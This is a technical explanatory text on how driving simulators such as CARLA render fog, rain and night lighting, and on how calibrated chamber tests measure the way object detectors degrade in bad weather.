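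Physically based rendering follows light through the scene and calculates radiance, the amount of light at each wavelength that travels towards the camera. A separate program then passes this light through a model of the lens and sensor, whose scattering, saturation and noise can be set from measurements. ISETHDR, a synthetic dataset of high-dynamic-range driving scenes that includes night roads and tunnels, uses this method. A tester can run the same scene through two simulated sensors and compare whether a pedestrian next to headlights stays visible in each image.

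Because light adds up, the renderer can also calculate each group of lamps separately and combine them later:

L = w₁ L(sky) + w₂ L(street lamps) + w₃ L(headlights) + w₄ L(other lights).

Changing one weight dims the street lamps or brightens the headlights without another slow rendering. Testers can therefore vary the light sources in a night scene, and the labels stay exact because nothing moves. Moving the sun or a pedestrian requires a new rendering, which can take minutes or longer, so the method suits fixed scenes better than simulations in which the car reacts to what its detector finds.

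A laboratory test with a real camera doesn't need to approximate the lens. Alam and colleagues compare images of the same scene under glare and under uniform light, and treat the algorithm's result in uniform light as the correct answer. This isolates the effect of glare on real hardware, but the reference isn't ground truth, so if the detector misses a car in both images, the test records no error.

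Generative models start from video instead of calculating the lighting. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Transfer takes a text description and control videos, such as depth, object outlines or segmentation, and produces a new video with the same layout in different light. It can turn a simulated noon drive into a convincing night drive without anyone modelling street lamps. However, the tester loses control of the sun's position, because a request for "sunset" specifies no altitude or azimuth. Shadows may point in directions that don't match the sun, and no setting removes only the shadows, which is how researchers using X-Plane explained TaxiNet's afternoon failures.

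The labels also become less certain. The original boxes remain correct only if the generative model keeps every object in place, which didn't always happen in Gurbindo and colleagues' edited images. On a real unlit road, a pedestrian in black may be almost invisible to the camera. But the model receives an outline or a depth map that clearly marks the person, so it may draw a visible pedestrian where a real camera would record only darkness, which could make the test too easy.

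## How simulators draw rain and fog

Rain and fog fill the air between the camera and the object. To draw fog, the renderer uses a formula that fades distant objects. It draws rain as streaks, a lens effect and a shiny road.

### How fog fades an object

Fog droplets scatter away some of the light travelling from an object to the camera. They also scatter daylight into the camera, which adds a pale veil. The standard formula, Koschmieder's model, combines both effects:

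I = J × t + A × (1 − t), with t = exp(−β × d),

where J is the object's brightness in clear air, d its distance, t the share of its light that reaches the camera and A the brightness of the fog. The extinction coefficient β is higher in thicker fog. Panwar and colleagues used this formula to add fog to their CARLA images.

Meteorological visibility V is the distance at which transmittance t falls to 5%, so the attenuation coefficient β is about 3 / V. At distance d, an object keeps 0.05^(d/V) of its contrast.

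| Distance to the object | Contrast left, visibility 100 m | Contrast left, visibility 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 47% | 22% |
| 50 m | 22% | 5% |

These figures apply to contrast between surfaces at the same distance, such as a car's windows and its paint. Fog can increase the contrast between a car and a more distant background. Suppose a car with a brightness of 60 is 50 metres away, and the trees behind it, 200 metres away, have a brightness of 70. In fog with a brightness of 204 and a visibility of 100 metres, the car's brightness becomes 172 and the trees' becomes 204. The difference grows from 10 to 32, and the car appears as a darker shape against a pale background.

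In Guo's daytime CARLA tests, a detector trained on CARLA's bad weather unexpectedly found a red car from farther away in medium fog than in thin fog. Guo suggests that the fog raised the contrast between the car and its background. A detector trained only on COCO photographs did worse in medium fog, perhaps because it relied more on details of the car that the fog had faded.

### From a fog setting to a visibility

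CARLA uses Unreal Engine's height fog, which also fades objects exponentially but has different settings. In Unreal's formula, a fog density of ρ halves the light from an object every 10/ρ metres, which gives a visibility of about 43/ρ metres. Three other settings can change this:

- The start distance leaves the air near the camera clear, so only the distance beyond it counts in the formula.
- The height falloff makes the fog thinner higher up, so a camera on a bridge may look through less fog than one on the road below.
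- The maximum opacity, which monoDrive offers, limits how much the fog can hide. At 0.9, an object keeps 10% of its contrast at any distance, so the fog has no visibility distance in the 5% sense.

CARLA has changed how it converts its fog density setting to Unreal's density. In the Unreal Engine 5 version, *Weather.cpp* multiplies the setting by 0.001. A comment in that file describes an earlier rule that divided the setting by 100, which made the fog ten times as dense. The table applies Unreal's formula to both rules, for a camera at the base of the fog.

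| CARLA fog density | Estimated visibility, earlier rule | Estimated visibility, current rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 216 m | 2,160 m |
| 40 | 108 m | 1,080 m |
| 60 | 72 m | 720 m |
| 100 | 43 m | 432 m |

These estimates come from a formula, and a tester would still have to check them against rendered images. But they show how much the meaning of a density value depends on the version of CARLA. Beck and colleagues predicted that openpilot would crash at fog densities above about 60, which would mean a visibility of about 70 metres under the earlier rule and 700 metres under the current one. Their older version of CARLA may have used neither rule.

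Under the current rule, even CARLA's thickest fog is fairly light. It meets the meteorological definition of fog, which is visibility below 1,000 metres, but wouldn't quite meet the 400-metre limit in a French road standard cited in *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020). According to a comment in the code, the maximum is also too thin to imitate the haze of heavy rain. Testers can raise the multiplier, but they then have to report it along with the fog density.

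The earlier code also treated the fog's start distance, which the tester gives in metres, as centimetres, so fog that should have started 50 metres away started half a metre from the camera. The fog also stopped abruptly at 1 kilometre, so buildings beyond that looked sharp while nearer ones were foggy.

To calibrate the setting, a tester can place a black-and-white board at a known distance and compare the brightness difference between its halves with and without fog. The exposure has to stay fixed, and the tester has to undo the tone curve, since both change the difference. If 55% of the difference remains at 20 metres, the visibility is

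V = 20 × ln 0.05 / ln 0.55 = 100 metres.

Repeating the measurement at other distances would show whether the fog follows the formula.

Several researchers have added fog of a chosen visibility themselves instead of using CARLA's fog setting. *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) added fog to CARLA images at six visibilities from 30 to 80 metres. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) added fog to real photographs at 30, 50 and 75 metres, because real datasets typically don't record visibility. *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024) built fog with a stated visibility into CARLA, but only for lidar, which measures distance with laser light, so the fog in the camera image remains uncalibrated.

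*SynFog* (2024) describes a more thorough check. The researchers filled a chamber with real fog, took a picture every second as it cleared, and measured its density with a laser. They then rebuilt the chamber in the 3D program Blender and simulated the same densities. Colours changed with fog density in the same way in the simulated images as in the photographs. The same procedure could calibrate CARLA's fog.

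### What CARLA draws when it rains

CARLA's precipitation setting has no unit, so a value of 50 doesn't mean 50 millimetres of rain per hour. In the current code, the setting controls falling rain and an effect on the lens, and darkens a heavily overcast sky.

CARLA draws rain inside a box around each camera that extends 40 metres ahead and 20 metres to either side. The number of drops is proportional to the rain setting. Because the rain stops at 40 metres, a car 45 metres away is behind as much rain as one 150 metres away. Real rain obscures objects more the farther away they are, so CARLA probably makes distant cars too easy to see unless the tester also adds fog.

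Whether the image shows drops on the lens depends on the version. The current code applies an image effect called LensRain to every camera whenever precipitation is above zero. Because the effect changes the finished image, it can distort or cover what is in the frame but can't bring in light from outside it. A real raindrop can bring in such light because it redirects light from a field of view of about 165°, according to earlier work cited in *Challenges in Object Detection Under Rainy Weather Conditions* (Hasirlioglu and Riener, 2019). A street lamp outside the frame could therefore brighten a drop inside it.

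The weather object in CARLA has 14 settings, and none controls windscreen wipers or the spray from other vehicles. Drops build up on a windscreen between wipes. Rothmeier and Huber (2021), in *Performance Evaluation of Object Detection Algorithms Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, describe an earlier test with a camera behind a wet windscreen, in which false detections rose in proportion to the number of drops. A detector may therefore work just after a wipe and fail just before the next one. Spray can hide the back of a lorry after the rain has stopped, and a CARLA sweep would miss this effect.

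The puddle and wetness settings make the road reflect more light, and Guo's tests suggest that in CARLA this affects detection more than the falling rain does. Guo compared two conditions at 20 strengths from 5 to 100. One had rain, puddles and a wet surface, and the other was wet but had no falling rain. At night, detection distance fell sharply in both once the strength passed 70, in some cases to below 20 metres, and the wet road alone could reduce it as much as the wet road with rain. Guo blames reflections of street lamps and car lights. Real falling rain might impair detection more than CARLA's does.

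Real rain and fog scatter a car's headlights back towards its camera. The droplets just in front of the car are the brightest, and they can hide a pedestrian farther away. Unreal's standard height fog gets its colour from the sun and sky, so headlights don't brighten it, but they can brighten its separate volumetric fog. A tester can check whether a CARLA map uses volumetric fog by rendering an empty road in night fog with the headlights on and then off. If the headlights brighten the road but not the air, the simulator is leaving out the scattered light, and its foggy nights are probably too easy for the detector.

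### Rain settings that had no effect

Comments in CARLA's code describe two faults in the Unreal Engine 5 version that could have spoiled a rain sweep. The simulator had switched off the routine that makes falling rain follow each camera. It also scaled wetness down twice, which turned a setting of 90 into 0.009 instead of 0.9. The road stayed dry at every setting, so anyone sweeping wetness would have concluded that wet roads never affect a detector.

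The lens effect could cause the opposite error. It stays on an existing camera after the rain stops unless the code explicitly removes it, so a dry run that reuses the camera from a rainy run would still have rain on the lens. Running the dry condition both before and after the rain would reveal this.

### Rain and tyre grip

CARLA's weather settings don't change tyre grip. To make a road slippery, a script has to use a separate tool, such as a friction trigger, which changes the friction of wheels inside a chosen area.

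Guo's separate braking simulation uses a friction coefficient of 0.60 for a dry road and 0.40 for a rainy one. With these values, a car braking fully from 50 km/h needs about 16 metres to stop on the dry road and 25 on the rainy one. A CARLA sweep that counts collisions therefore understates the danger of rain, even if its images are perfect.

### Tests in measured rain

Hasirlioglu and Riener report that, in tests by Duthon and colleagues, artificial rain of about 40 mm/h barely affected how well a simple algorithm found corners in an image, while about 130 mm/h had a strong effect. Zhang, Carballo and colleagues (2021), in *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, class anything above 25 mm/h as heavy rain, so even quite heavy rain may leave the corners in an image mostly intact. A neural network also uses other features, though.

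Hasirlioglu and Riener tested car detection in 100 mm/h of rain at CARISSMA, a test hall in Ingolstadt. With a dummy car 10 metres away, the rain lowered the classification score from 0.89 to 0.70 and the strength of the car's edges in the image by 49%. The camera stood outside the rain, so there were no drops on the lens and the loss came from the air and the wet surroundings. But the detector was an old design that found the car by its edges and then classified it with AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. The detector failed at 30 metres even without rain.

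*Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset* (Fadl, Schön and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of newer detectors in the same hall. The dataset has 50 rain sequences, covering five intensities at ten distances, and ten fog sequences with a continuous record of visibility. The table gives the confidence of two COCO-trained detectors for a pedestrian dummy. A dash means the confidence was below the threshold of 0.5.

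| Condition | Distance | YOLO11x | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 50 m | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Rain, 80 mm/h | 40 m | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Rain, 80 mm/h | 50 m | – | 0.83 |
| Rain, 100 mm/h | 40 m | – | 0.87 |
| Fog, visibility 100 m | 20 m | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Fog, visibility 30 m | 10 m | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Fog, visibility 10 m | 10 m | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Both detectors became clearly less confident beyond 30 metres. At 40 metres, YOLO11x found the dummy in 80 mm/h rain with a confidence of 0.51, just above the threshold, and missed it at 100 mm/h. Its confidence may have dropped only very slightly between the two. DETR still found the dummy with high confidence, but it also scored higher than YOLO11x in dry air, and Fadl and colleagues didn't measure false alarms.

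CARLA's precipitation setting has no unit, so a detector that fails at 100 may be failing in ordinary heavy rain or in a cloudburst. Rendering the Ingolstadt scene at several settings and comparing the loss of edge strength at each with the measured 49% would roughly match one setting to one rain intensity.

### Tests in measured fog

Rothmeier and Huber tested eight versions of four detectors in thick fog in the Ingolstadt hall. All eight had been trained on COCO photographs. A dummy car moved away from the camera over 50 metres, five times in clear air and five times in fog. The table gives each version's average precision at an IoU of 0.5.

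| Detector | Clear air | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, standard training | 0.999 | 0.807 |
| RetinaNet, three times as long | 0.997 | 0.515 |
| Faster R-CNN, standard training | 0.998 | 0.728 |
| Faster R-CNN, three times as long | 0.992 | 0.526 |
| SSD-512 | 0.983 | 0.361 |
| YOLOv3-416 | 0.996 | 0.181 |
| SSD-300 | 0.893 | 0.080 |
| YOLOv3-spp | 0.907 | 0.068 |

Most of these detectors score about the same in clear air, but scores in fog range from 0.068 to 0.807. The two RetinaNet versions differ only in training time, yet the one trained longer did much worse in fog. Rothmeier and Huber suggest that it had adapted too closely to its training photographs. The fog density at which one detector fails is therefore a poor predictor of when another will fail, even one of the same design. The test used only one scene with one car, so the ranking could change on a busy street.

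The fog in this test may also have been thinner than stated. Rothmeier and Huber report a human visual range of 20 metres in the hall's densest fog, but they could still see the car clearly up to frame 150. At 24 frames per second and 20 km/h, the car would have been about 35 metres away by then. With a meteorological visibility of 20 metres, it would have kept only 0.5% of its contrast, about one brightness level out of 256. Either the fog along the camera's line of sight was thinner, or the quoted visual range isn't based on the 5% definition.

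Fadl and colleagues found that visibility in the hall fluctuates as the fog touches cold walls and the floor, so they recommend averaging it over at least 30 seconds. These fluctuations could explain how both of their detectors found the dummy at 10 metres when the measured visibility was only 10 metres.

*A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019) describes a climate chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, France, that can produce the same visibility with small or large droplets. Droplet size affects how light spreads around a lamp, so two fogs with the same visibility could look different at night. CARLA's fog density setting doesn't distinguish between such fogs.

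### The same test in two simulators

Borg and colleagues (2021) ran the same kind of automated search in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, to find dangerous situations for a pedestrian detection system in a very simple scene. The search exposed weaknesses in both simulators, but identical scenarios produced notably different results, including different safety violations. The cars and pedestrians also moved differently, so image quality wasn't the only possible cause. The search varied the movement of the car and the pedestrian but not the weather, so its results don't show how well a fog or rain failure would carry over from one simulator to the other.

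A weather failure probably carries over less easily from one simulator to another, because each has its own fog and rain settings. If a detector fails at a fog density of 60 in one simulator and passes at 60 in another, the reason may just be that visibility differs between them. A fair comparison would set both simulators to the same measured visibility, such as 70 metres, and use the same car, distance and camera.

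If the detector still failed in only one of the two simulators, the tester could compare the car's contrast in the two images. Equal contrast would suggest that something else in that simulator, such as its shadows or road texture, caused the failure. A failure in both would be stronger evidence that the detector would fail in real fog, but not proof, because both simulators may leave out the same effects, such as light scattered from headlights.
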